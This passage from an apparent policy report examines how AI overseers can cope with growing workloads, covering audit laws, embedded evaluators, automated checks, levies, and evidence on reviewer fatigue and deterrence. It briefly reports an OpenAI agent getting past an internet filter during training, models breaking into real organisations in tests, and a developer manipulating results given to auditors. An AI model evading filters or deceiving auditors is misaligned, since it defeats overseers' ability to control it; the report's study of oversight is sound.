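California passed two laws on the subject in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, tells the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary in its announcement. A developer may still want an assessment because a court can consider an audit in a lawsuit over harm, although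 the audit does not settle the case.

The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out certain AI audits in California must register with the state, and the public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the digest of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. This change is worrying because the companies being audited are also the best-paying employers in the field.

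Neither state adds much capacity before 2028. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", that would license verification organisations and require large developers to hire them. This is close to what Hadfield and Clark proposed.

### Who chooses the auditor

Illinois and California both let the developer choose its auditor and pay the fee. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this can matter. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants that had to submit outside audits of their pollution. The plants normally hired their own auditors, who reported that about 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was about 59 per cent.

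For roughly half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

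The experiment is strong evidence that the usual arrangement corrupts audits, but it can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. A smoke measurement is also easier to repeat than a judgement about an AI company. If two teams disagree about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, there may be no agreed instrument to show which is right. The second team can at least rerun the first team's tests and compare the results.

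The new American laws adopt little of this. Even when an auditor's fee doesn't depend on the result, the client still pays it and can choose another auditor next year. Once California has its register, the state could collect the fees and assign registered auditors at random, with a second team repeating perhaps a fifth of the work. This would be a cheap improvement, since it would mainly change who pays the auditors and add little to their cost.

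The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator adds capacity by relying on the company's own staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft on its behalf. More than a thousand Boeing employees had this authority, supervised by an FAA office of a few dozen people. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), Boeing had updated and installed the flight-control software without adequate review.

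A US House of Representatives committee investigated the certification and published its findings in 2020. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had called the result catastrophic. The committee found that several employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test, but none of them had told the agency.

Aviation has used delegation for decades with a very good safety record, and delegation alone didn't cause the crashes. Davis and colleagues list conditions that normally support aircraft certification, including independent auditors, traceable procedures, and tests of the whole system when the fault could lie there. They find that AI audits mostly lack these conditions. An AI regulator that copied the delegation without them would gain working hours but have few people able to tell whether the delegates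 were using those hours well.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. These "embedded evaluators" would see far more than testers who use a model from outside. Most would come from a few small groups, mainly non-profits, such as METR and Apollo Research. It is unclear who will pay them, what they will see and whom they will report to, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

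Evaluators' freedom to publish is also in dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", but Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publications in early October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports, but said that it redacts confidential information. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that more than 200 researchers have signed a letter calling for full independence, wide access and protection from retaliation.

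One proposal to protect trade secrets would also use up capacity. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Under that rule, ten developers hosting two evaluators each would need 20 people, even if each developer had only enough work for one.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how little an invited evaluator may get to see. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe it as the only external investigation. Three researchers each spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report.

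### When data can replace access

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether more data or more computation could make up for an auditor's lack of deep access. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how much of a model's inner workings the auditor could access, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was.

More access made little difference to measuring fairness, where the auditor had to estimate how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people. With a reasonably large network, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An auditor who sees enough of the model's outputs can estimate the difference from them alone, because it is the difference between two averages of those outputs.

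But detecting manipulation depended on the auditor's access to the model. The developer manipulated results by sometimes reporting the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. An auditor that saw only the final predictions did no better than guessing, no matter how many queries it made or how large its network was.

Results for detecting language models' lies fell in between. Goyal and colleagues scored each auditor by the chance that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts but no view of the model's internals, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and a view of one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer.

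A national authority that checks hiring tools for discrimination could therefore do much of this work by buying data and computing time, which is much easier than a legal fight over access. That approach won't suffice for an overseer who suspects a frontier developer of hiding something. The exact figures may not generalize, since the fairness and manipulation tests used tiny models with five inputs.

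### Letting software do the checking

Regulators have started to use AI. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK regulators expand generative AI use in oversight*, reports on four British regulators. One of them, the Competition and Markets Authority, has built an AI agent that moves through websites as a customer would and records the prices and prompts it encounters. The authority has since opened investigations into eight businesses and sent advisory letters to 100 others. A small team checking websites by hand would struggle to cover that many, although the figures don't show how many of the cases staff would have found anyway.

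Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tried something similar, using language models to look for websites that make it hard to cancel a subscription. The models did much of the work, but they misread some pages, and people had to check the results. Lagonsin adds that testing such tools before use takes time because staff must first write the correct answers.

The Mills Review (2026), which the FCA commissioned on the long-term effects of AI on retail finance, proposes automated supervision, which generally means that software checks firms continuously and staff concentrate on what it flags. The case for it is strongest where firms use AI agents that act in seconds, because a regulator who reads a report months later can't prevent much. But the Review also warns, in a passage quoted by *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, that it may be unclear who is responsible when AI makes the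 decisions. The FCA would have the same difficulty if its own software wrongly cleared a firm.

Naito objects that a checking tool that can make mistakes must itself be checked. If the official accountable for a decision approves whatever an untested tool recommends, nobody has reviewed the decision.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) offers a partial answer for American agencies. Each agency would keep a file on every AI tool it uses, recording the tool's purpose, tests and versions, and a significant change to the tool could require a new public procedure. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their tools properly. One audit of a tool can cover thousands of decisions, so the work of oversight grows more slowly than the number of decisions.

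Suppose software reduces the human time for each system from 25 hours to ten, and checking the software takes 200 hours a year. The overseer has 800 hours left, enough for 80 of its 100 systems, twice as many as before. If its staff and the number of systems both double, it still needs only 200 hours to check the software and can cover 180 of the 200 systems. But each system still takes ten hours of human work, so the total work keeps growing with the number of systems.

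The 200 hours may also be optimistic. An overseer can test a tool by planting faults at random. If the tool finds all of 59 planted faults, the overseer can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of similar faults. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent requires the tool to find all of 299. The tool may do much worse on faults that nobody thought to plant. In the lie-detection experiment, auditors with full access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on new kinds. Software is therefore useful for finding familiar faults in large numbers of ordinary systems, but it would be risky to use it in place of people looking for new faults in the most advanced ones.

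### Levies and shared experts

A levy makes companies pay for their own supervision, as nuclear and drug companies already do in the US. The FCA is also funded by fees from the firms it regulates. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges very large platforms an annual fee of up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income, which helps explain why it could staff its platform team more generously. The AI Act has no such fee to fund the AI Office. If the US charged AI developers 0.05 per cent of revenue, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would pay $10 million a year, as much as CAISI's annual budget.

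How a levy is charged determines whether it keeps up with the overseer's work. A fixed annual sum pays for a fixed number of hours. If the overseer charges per model, its income rises with the number of models but falls behind when each check takes longer. An hourly fee for review accounts for both the number of models and the length of each check, so funding, at least, would grow as fast as the load.

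The American AI laws only begin to do this. California's registration fees will go into a fund for running the register, but the legislature still has to release the money. Illinois will charge developers a fee when they file a disclosure statement with its emergency management agency, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. Neither fee seems designed to pay for testing models.

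Levies make an overseer somewhat dependent on the companies that pay them. When American drug companies agreed to fees in 1992, the FDA accepted target times for its reviews in return. Similar deadlines could push an AI overseer back to shallow checks. Levies also risk legal challenges. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the platform fees charged to Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act.

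Regulators can get more out of existing experts by sharing them. If five regulators each need someone to test a model one day a week, one full-time specialist can serve them all, whereas separately they would probably hire nobody. The AI Act lets national authorities call on the EU's panel of 60 independent experts, possibly for a fee, and the four British regulators have found that working together avoids duplication. SB 813 also directs California's agency to accept, where it can, audits that companies have already had under similar rules, which could save auditors from repeating work.

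Pooling doesn't add specialists, though, so the gains end once everyone in the pool is busy. A pool can also fail when it is most needed. If a flaw in one widely used model affects banks, hospitals and employers in the same week, all five regulators will want the same specialist.

### Limiting what reviewers receive

Naito would limit the work instead. An office would fix how many hours its reviewers spend on submissions, for example 100 a week. They would review each submission properly and carry over whatever they hadn't finished. Each person could submit only a set number of items per period. A formula would estimate how demanding each item is from features a computer can count, such as pages and references, so reviewers wouldn't spend time deciding what to review.

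Anyone who wants to submit more items, or very demanding ones, has to spend their own time waiting. In Naito's example, they go to an office that checks their identity and wait there two hours for each point of the item's excess score, so an excess score of eight means a 16-hour wait. Charging money would be worse, because a fee high enough to trouble a rich company would exclude many other people. Naito presents this unpleasant arrangement to show that an office can limit its load without judging the content of submissions, and doesn't recommend it as it stands.

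In Naito's simulation, the full scheme delays overload by a median of three years compared with extra hiring alone, from year five to year eight. The delay is between one and four years in the middle half of the runs. These results depend on assumed parameters, since nobody has tried the scheme. If submitters learn to exploit the formula within about six years, the advantage disappears in most runs. Even with the scheme, in the median run, demand in year ten is twice what the reviewers can handle, so half of it has to wait or go elsewhere.

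Requiring applicants to wait in person would not deter a frontier developer, which could easily afford to pay someone to sit in an office for a week. The fixed limit on review time is more useful, provided that developers can't release a model until its review is finished. Otherwise, models could be in use while still waiting for review. Limits may also meet legal resistance. The US patent office adopted a rule in 2007 that capped the number of claims in an application, but withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge.

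### When developers pause

Developers reduced the load themselves in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

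OpenAI went further in September, after one of its agents got past an internet filter during training. The company paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

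These pauses gave overseers some relief without any public spending. If a company doesn't release a model, a government institute doesn't have to check it that month, and the company's own reviewers have fewer training logs to read. But a two-week pause covers less than 4 per cent of a year, and the work comes back when training resumes. Pausing tests has a further drawback, because it reduces the testers' load by removing the check. Anthropic had good reason to stop tests in which its models had broken into real organisations, but during the suspension nobody learned much from outside tests about those models' hacking abilities.

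The companies also decide for themselves when to resume after a pause. The slower pace of development that Amodei has called for would achieve more than occasional pauses if developers kept to it, because it would reduce the new work arriving each year. So far it depends on competitors trusting one another, so overseers can't plan their staffing around it.

### What keeps up with a growing load

When the load grows quickly, even doubling an overseer's capacity delays overload by only a few years, so the remedies differ most in their effects after that.

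| Remedy | What it changes | What happens as the load grows |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary outside audits | Adds hours once | Developers may buy no more of them |
| Compulsory outside audits | Makes spending grow with the number of developers | Auditors have to become more numerous too |
| Automated checks | Cuts the hours per system once | The remaining human work still grows |
| Shared experts | Cuts wasted time once | Gains end when everyone is busy |
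| Fixed levy | Adds hours once | The money falls behind |
| Levy for each hour of review | Makes income grow with the load | Works while there are people to hire |
| Limit on admitted work | Slows the load that reaches reviewers | The queue outside gets longer |
| Short pause | Postpones some work | The work returns |
| Lasting slowdown in releases | Slows the growth of the load | Works while developers comply |

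Only a limit on admitted work or a lasting slowdown reduces how fast the load grows. Compulsory audits and hourly levies do not slow that growth, but they allow capacity to grow with it. That is enough when there are few developers and all of them are rich. Ten frontier companies could easily pay for a full check of every major model, so once enough people have learned to do the checks, the choice between bounded and exhaustive oversight is largely avoidable for those companies.

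Overload is much harder to avoid for ordinary AI systems. Thousands of firms can put them on the market, many couldn't afford 25 hours of a specialist's time, and a strict limit would keep harmless products waiting for years. The most promising remedy is to automate checks and have people review a sample of what the software clears.

None of this helps immediately, because the overseer has to recruit and train the people a levy pays for. Until they are ready, it still has to decide which 40 systems to check.

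## Whether overload makes overseers miss more

An overseer with 1,000 hours to review 100 systems can spend ten hours on each, or 25 hours each on 40 of them. Which plan finds more faults depends on how much reviewers miss under strain. A hurried reviewer may skip the slow parts of a check, and a tired one may avoid anything that leads to an argument. Deadlines can force a decision before the review is finished, and reviewers who rarely find faults may stop expecting them.

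Researchers have measured these effects mostly in patents, food safety, medicines and visual search, and rarely in AI oversight. They have generally found that strain makes people miss more, but the size of the effect varies widely. A small effect wouldn't justify leaving 60 systems unchecked.

### Less time for each item

The US patent office is an unusually good place to study hurried reviewers because it gives examiners less time per application as they are promoted. An examiner at pay grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours for an application in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, while one at GS-14 gets 23.4. In compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the figures are 19.7 and 10.2 hours.

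In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so differences in strictness between examiners don't affect the result. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within a field, so promoted examiners are unlikely to have received better ones.

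The same examiner granted more patents after each promotion. At GS-14 the grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher than at GS-7, or 10.3 points higher after allowing for years of experience. Examiners also relied less on obviousness, the most time-consuming ground for rejection, which often requires piecing together several earlier inventions. Some of the extra patents were probably weak. Among inventions also submitted to the European and Japanese patent offices, which spend more on each application, those approved by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to be patented in both places than those approved by GS-7 examiners.

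Promotion to the top grades also reduces how much approval examiners need from a supervisor, so carelessness might explain the rise in grants. But grants also rose after earlier promotions that left formal supervision unchanged, and they eventually fell again when an examiner stayed at one grade long enough. Frakes and Wasserman think this pattern fits examiners learning to work within a new time limit better than it fits examiners who have stopped trying.

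The office also measures output much more often than quality. Frakes and Wasserman explain in an earlier version of the paper that examiners earn credits for a first decision and for closing a case, and that the office strongly encourages them to meet a quota every two weeks. One junior examiner described the job to consultants as "essentially fighting for my life".

Examiners who run out of time usually err toward approval, because the law requires them to grant any application they can't show a reason to refuse. An overworked AI regulator that has to prove a fault before it can act would likewise tend to let faults through. Under approval regulation, overwork would be more likely to cause delays or unfair refusals.

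Rejections fell by less than half when examiners' time was halved, though. According to Frakes and Wasserman, if every examiner had as many hours as those at GS-7, the office's grant rate would be about 14 percentage points below the actual 68 per cent, so it would reject about 46 per cent of applications. A GS-14 examiner, with about half the time, would reject about 27 per cent, or roughly 60 per cent as many. A given number of hours at the GS-14 pace would therefore produce more rejections in total, because it would cover about twice as many applications. This rough calculation assumes that all the extra rejections would be correct.

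The patent office doesn't get this benefit because it has to examine every application. Frakes and Wasserman have proposed giving examiners more time for each one, which would improve the office's decisions. An AI overseer with a fixed number of hours can examine some systems in more depth only by leaving others unchecked.

### Tired inspectors

Fatigue has a smaller effect in the best study of inspectors' working days, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017). The study analysed 12,017 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska and in one county each in Illinois and New Jersey. It compared each inspector's citations at a restaurant or shop with the same inspector's citations there on other occasions.

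Inspectors cited 3.15 per cent fewer violations for each inspection they had already done that day. They cited 5.07 per cent fewer when an inspection was likely to run past their usual finishing time. Kitchens where the inspection was likely to run late had averaged 3.1 violations on the previous visit, compared with 2.3 elsewhere, which suggests that inspectors were not leaving the cleanest kitchens until last.

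These losses are small. An average inspection produced only 2.4 citations, so an inspector on the fourth visit of the day would miss about one extra violation in every four or five such visits. The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, estimates that better scheduling could uncover 11 per cent more violations, but that figure includes both less fatigue and a doubling of a second effect, which makes inspectors stricter just after they visit a place that did badly. In the 2017 version, removing the effect of earlier inspections raised citations by 3.1 per cent, and removing the effect of late finishes raised them by 1.4 per cent.

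The number of illnesses the missing citations would prevent is less certain. Ibanez and Toffel use earlier research in Los Angeles to calculate that 11 per cent more citations could mean 44 per cent fewer hospital admissions for food poisoning. The figure falls to 22 per cent if the newly cited violations are half as dangerous as the others. They suggest limiting or evening out the number of inspections each inspector does in a day, which often costs nothing.

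Familiarity may matter more than tiredness. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) found that Florida inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27 per cent more violations than those who had been there before. It concludes that inspectors pay more attention on a first visit, but also that restaurants learn what a particular inspector cares about and fix those things. This complicates the case for keeping experienced reviewers. An AI overseer would do well to keep its staff for years but move them between developers, as the US nuclear regulator does with its resident inspectors.

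Tired people don't always become lenient. Ibanez and Toffel cite a study in which eight judges refused parole more often as they worked through the day's cases. Critics have objected that the order of those cases was not random, but fatigue could plausibly make judges stricter and food inspectors more lenient, because refusing parole and passing a kitchen both leave things as they are.

The percentages probably don't transfer to AI. A food inspection takes about an hour and follows a checklist, while a model evaluation may take weeks, which gives evaluators time to rest. The study is more relevant to people who make many short decisions a day, such as a developer's staff approving an AI agent's actions.

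### Queues and deadlines

A queue doesn't make reviewers less observant, but it leaves faults unexamined for longer and gives managers a strong reason to shorten each check. In the simple queue described earlier, the average time from a system's arrival to the end of its check is:

time in the system = average length of a check × 1 / (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the team's time that incoming work takes up. At 80 per cent, the total time a system is waiting or being checked is five times the length of the check, and at 95 per cent it is 20 times. For a team that does 25-hour checks and works 40 hours a week, that means about three weeks at 80 per cent and more than twelve weeks at 95 per cent. Once ρ reaches 100 per cent, the queue has no stable length, which is why the backlog at the US vulnerability database kept growing.

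Suppose a manager whose team is busy 95 per cent of the time cuts each check by a tenth, from 25 hours to 22.5. The team is then busy 85.5 per cent of the time, and the average time in the system falls from 500 hours to about 155. Developers will notice the faster turnaround immediately, but nobody will see what the reviewers would have found in the lost 2.5 hours, so the manager may well make the same cut next year.

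A deadline makes this pressure formal, as when the FDA accepted target times for drug reviews in return for fees. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the agency approved in the last two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times.

Approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadlines, and the drugs approved in those weeks had more problems later. Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high as for other drugs, and their odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American medicine, were 4.4 times as high. The odds that a company would discontinue at least one form of the drug, such as a particular tablet, were 3.3 times as high.

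These ratios are large but imprecise, because few drugs are ever withdrawn. The 95 per cent confidence interval for withdrawals runs from 1.3 to 27.8. The effect of the deadline is also hard to separate from the risk of the drug itself. A risky medicine raises more questions and takes longer to review, so it may be more likely to reach the deadline. FDA staff disputed the study's data in a letter to the journal. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues published another study that again linked approvals just before a deadline with more safety problems.

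The study is a good warning for a government that wants AI approvals within a fixed number of days. A regulator could reduce the danger by letting reviewers pause the deadline when they find something they don't understand. Developers would then be less certain of their release dates, and that certainty is usually why companies ask for deadlines.

### Faults that hardly ever appear

Serious faults in AI systems should be rare if developers do their work properly, but people are bad at finding things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one picture in ten did, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did.

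Some of those misses were response errors. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people searching for rare targets often answered "no" too quickly and realised it at once. When participants could correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes.

But professionals looking for real dangers have the same problem. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 cancer cases into a hospital's normal breast-screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

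Looking at a picture takes seconds or minutes, so this research applies best to staff who scan many logs or alerts. Someone who spends three weeks testing one model has time to doubt a first impression. Still, Naito expects reviewers of AI output to check less as models become more accurate, and to miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

The rarity of faults therefore gives some support to bounded oversight. If an overseer can choose systems that are more likely to be faulty, its reviewers will see faults more often and may become better at noticing them. An overseer that checks everything could instead plant known faults among the real cases, as airports do when they add images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. This would also give it a direct estimate of how often its staff miss faults, which few overseers have.

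### People who review AI agents

Most of the direct evidence on AI comes from people who supervise agents as part of another job. In 2026 several researchers argued that these people can't keep up. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users approve an agent's requests so often that they stop reading them properly. An agent produces plans, explanations, tool calls and results faster than a person can read them, and the user is expected to judge them all while doing their own work.

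People cope with overload by taking shortcuts. Research that Mitchell and colleagues cite found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its automated tests. These shortcuts save time and usually work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or when the tests don't cover the fault.

Some kinds of damage remain even after overseers rest. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who leave the work to agents gradually lose the skills they need to check it, and that beginners may never acquire them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge similarly observed in 1983 that industrial operators who rarely control an automated process by hand are badly prepared to take over when something goes wrong. Careless approvals may also become training data, which would teach later models that the approved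 behaviour was acceptable.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses at important decisions, and employers to rotate reviewers and train them to recognise fatigue. Their position paper contains no new experiment and draws on other people's studies, many of them about chatbots or older kinds of automation. It explains convincingly why reviewers might miss more faults, but it can't establish how many more.

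The problem may be worse when agents work together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures of these systems. In that case, even a more alert reviewer would be too slow to intervene.

The best evidence against these fears comes from a software study. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) found that output doubled while the rates at which changes were merged (accepted into the shared code) and reverted (undone later) stayed flat. The merge rate should have risen if reviewers had started approving everything, and developers should have reverted more changes if much worse code had been getting through. These results are a good reason to doubt that review collapses when AI writes more of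 the code.

A flat revert rate is weaker evidence that reviewers are catching as much as before, because developers can revert only the faults that somebody notices. The share of changes that they revert because of a fault is roughly:

revert rate = p × (1 − d) × r

Here p is the share of changes with a fault, d is the detection rate in review, and r is the chance that somebody later notices an escaped fault and reverts the change. Suppose 10 per cent of changes are faulty, reviewers catch 60 per cent of those, and colleagues later revert half of the faulty changes that escape. The revert rate is then 2 per cent. If busier reviewers catch only 40 per cent, and their equally busy colleagues revert only a third of what escapes, the revert rate is still 2 per cent. But the share of changes with a fault that nobody removes has doubled, from 2 to 4 per cent. Since output has also doubled, there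 are four times as many of these faults.

These numbers are invented, and the real situation may be much better. AI tools may be writing better code or helping people review it, which would also keep the revert rate flat. But if the share of faulty changes and the quality of review both stay the same, doubling output doubles the number of faults that escape review. That may be tolerable in ordinary software, where a developer can undo a bad change in minutes, but it is more worrying when faults can cause irreversible harm.

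A better test would be to plant faults in the work reviewers receive and see whether they catch fewer as the volume rises. Companies could use Chan and colleagues' sabotage test for this by repeating it in busy and quiet weeks.

### Fewer thorough checks or more short ones

Evidence that hurried reviewers miss more doesn't prove that an overseer should check fewer systems. It has to weigh what a short check misses against what it would miss by not checking at all. Suppose that all 100 systems are equally likely to contain a serious fault, and that a check lasting h hours finds the fault with probability:

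d(h) = 1 − e^(−h/10)

With this curve, the overseer finds 9.5 per cent of a system's faults in the first hour and only 1.4 percentage points more in the twentieth. If it spends ten hours on each of the 100 systems, it finds 63 per cent of all faults. If it spends 20 hours on each of 50 systems, it finds 86 per cent of the faults in those 50, but only 43 per cent of the total. The curve is an assumption, and slightly higher than the 80 per cent used earlier for a 25-hour check. Checking all 100 systems would still find more faults under any curve where each extra hour adds less than the one before.

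Before reviewers can look for faults, however, they usually need to prepare, which may mean obtaining access, reading the documentation and connecting the model to their testing software. If this takes eight hours for each system, an overseer that checks all 100 has two hours left for each and finds 18 per cent of the faults. It finds the most faults, 35 per cent, by checking about 55 systems.

| Systems checked | Hours for each | Faults found, no preparation | Faults found, 8 hours' preparation |
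|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 63% | 18% |
| 80 | 12.5 | 57% | 29% |
| 55 | 18.2 | 46% | 35% |
| 50 | 20 | 43% | 35% |
| 40 | 25 | 37% | 33% |

The overseer should check all 100 systems if each takes less than about three hours of preparation. Beyond that, it finds more by leaving some out, and at a little over five hours, even checking only half of them finds more than checking all of them.

In AI oversight, preparation probably takes longer than that, at least for a complex system the overseer hasn't seen before. Some faults have the same effect as long preparation because a shallow check can't find them at all, as with the manipulated results in Goyal and colleagues' experiment. But standard documentation and shared testing software would shorten preparation, which would strengthen the case for checking everything.

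Fatigue could also make it better to check fewer systems, but only if it were severe. Without preparation time, checking 50 systems beats checking all 100 only if the heavier schedule lowers the detection rate of every check by about a third. An inspector's detection rate would fall that far only by about the thirteenth inspection of the day, at Ibanez and Toffel's rate of 3.15 per cent for each earlier inspection. Inspectors in their data did seven or more on 48 of 6,880 days. Ordinary tiredness is therefore a weak argument for leaving half the systems unchecked, although years of overwork may do far more damage if they drive experienced reviewers to resign.

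Unequal risks make a bigger difference. Suppose 20 of the 100 systems contain 80 per cent of the faults, and the overseer knows which 20 they are. If it spends all its time on those 20, at 50 hours each, it finds 79 per cent of all faults, compared with 63 per cent when it treats every system alike. If it instead gives those 20 about 32 hours each and the other 80 about four and a half, it finds 84 per cent. When checks need no preparation time, unequal risks are therefore a reason to check riskier systems more thoroughly, but a quick look at the safer ones is still worthwhile.

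Bounded oversight finds more faults only if preparation takes up much of each check, heavy workloads greatly reduce detection, or the overseer can tell which systems are riskier. When none of these is true, an overseer should spread its hours over all systems. The same ranking holds for irreversible harm in the simple model used earlier, because the chance of a catastrophe there also depends on coverage multiplied by detection rate.

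All these calculations assume that the overseer may shorten its checks. A law can rule that out by specifying what must be checked and how. In 2007 the US Congress required officials to scan every shipping container bound for the United States with imaging equipment and radiation detectors before it left a foreign port. The first deadline was July 2012, but the law lets the Department of Homeland Security extend it by two years at a time, and the department has done so repeatedly.

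In the early trials, officials scanned most containers at a few small ports but could not keep the rate above 5 per cent at two larger ones, the GAO reported in 2009. In 2016 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that scanning all the containers abroad would cost 22 to 32 billion dollars over ten years. Ports would also have needed room for the equipment, and foreign governments would have had to agree.

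A duty to check everything may therefore lead to no more checks if nobody provides the capacity. It could still be useful as a standard, since officials have to explain why they missed it and each extension puts the shortfall on record. Meanwhile, customs officers still use shipping data to choose which containers to scan.

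## Whether partial inspection deters or invites evasion

An overseer that checks 40 of its 100 systems may also improve the other 60, if their developers behave well in case they are checked. The case for bounded oversight relies on this effect, but the calculations so far have left it out because they counted only the faults that reviewers find. Developers may instead behave well only where they expect a check. Studies of workplaces, village roads and air pollution have found evidence of both responses.

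### When breaking a rule stops paying

The standard theory of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker argues that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money another way. Offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but different costs and benefits.

Becker uses a single probability, the chance that an offence leads to a conviction. An overseer can split it into the chance that it inspects a developer (a) and the detection rate of the inspection (d). If every violation it finds leads to a penalty F, and the developer would gain G by breaking the rule, a developer that cares only about the average result will comply when:

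a × d × F ≥ G

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could gain €60 million by skipping safety tests that the law requires. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover, the EU's maximum for developers of general-purpose models, would cost it €300 million. The developer complies if the probability a × d is at least 60 / 300, or 0.2.

An overseer whose checks find 80 per cent of violations can reach the 0.2 probability of detection needed for deterrence by checking a quarter of developers (0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2). If all 100 systems belong to developers like this one, 25 checks of 25 hours each would deter all of them and leave 375 of the overseer's 1,000 hours for other work. With 40 checks, the probability of detection rises to 0.32 and the expected fine is €96 million, which outweighs any smaller gain. Ten-hour checks of all 100 systems would also work if each found at least a fifth of violations,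 so deterrence doesn't by itself favour a few deep checks over many shallow ones.

The condition is harder to meet in practice. If the overseer usually fines companies 1 per cent of turnover instead of 3, the required probability rises to 0.6. If, in addition, only half of its findings survive a challenge in court, the required probability doubles to 1.2, which is impossible.

A fine costs much less to impose than an inspection, so raising fines looks like the cheapest remedy. Becker shows that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society's losses are smallest when the chance of conviction is tiny and the punishment is enormous. A combined probability of 2 per cent would deter the developer in the example if the fine were €3 billion. But that is 30 per cent of its turnover and ten times the legal maximum, and courts might hesitate to impose it. Becker also cites research on seven serious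 crimes in the United States, which found that offenders usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. If companies respond in the same way, cutting inspections and raising fines in proportion would weaken deterrence.

### Keeping developers guessing

Becker's condition treats the inspection rate as fixed, but an overseer may change it when developers change their behaviour. Game theorists model this interaction as the inspection game. In a simple version, the overseer decides whether to check and the developer decides whether to comply, and neither knows the other's choice.

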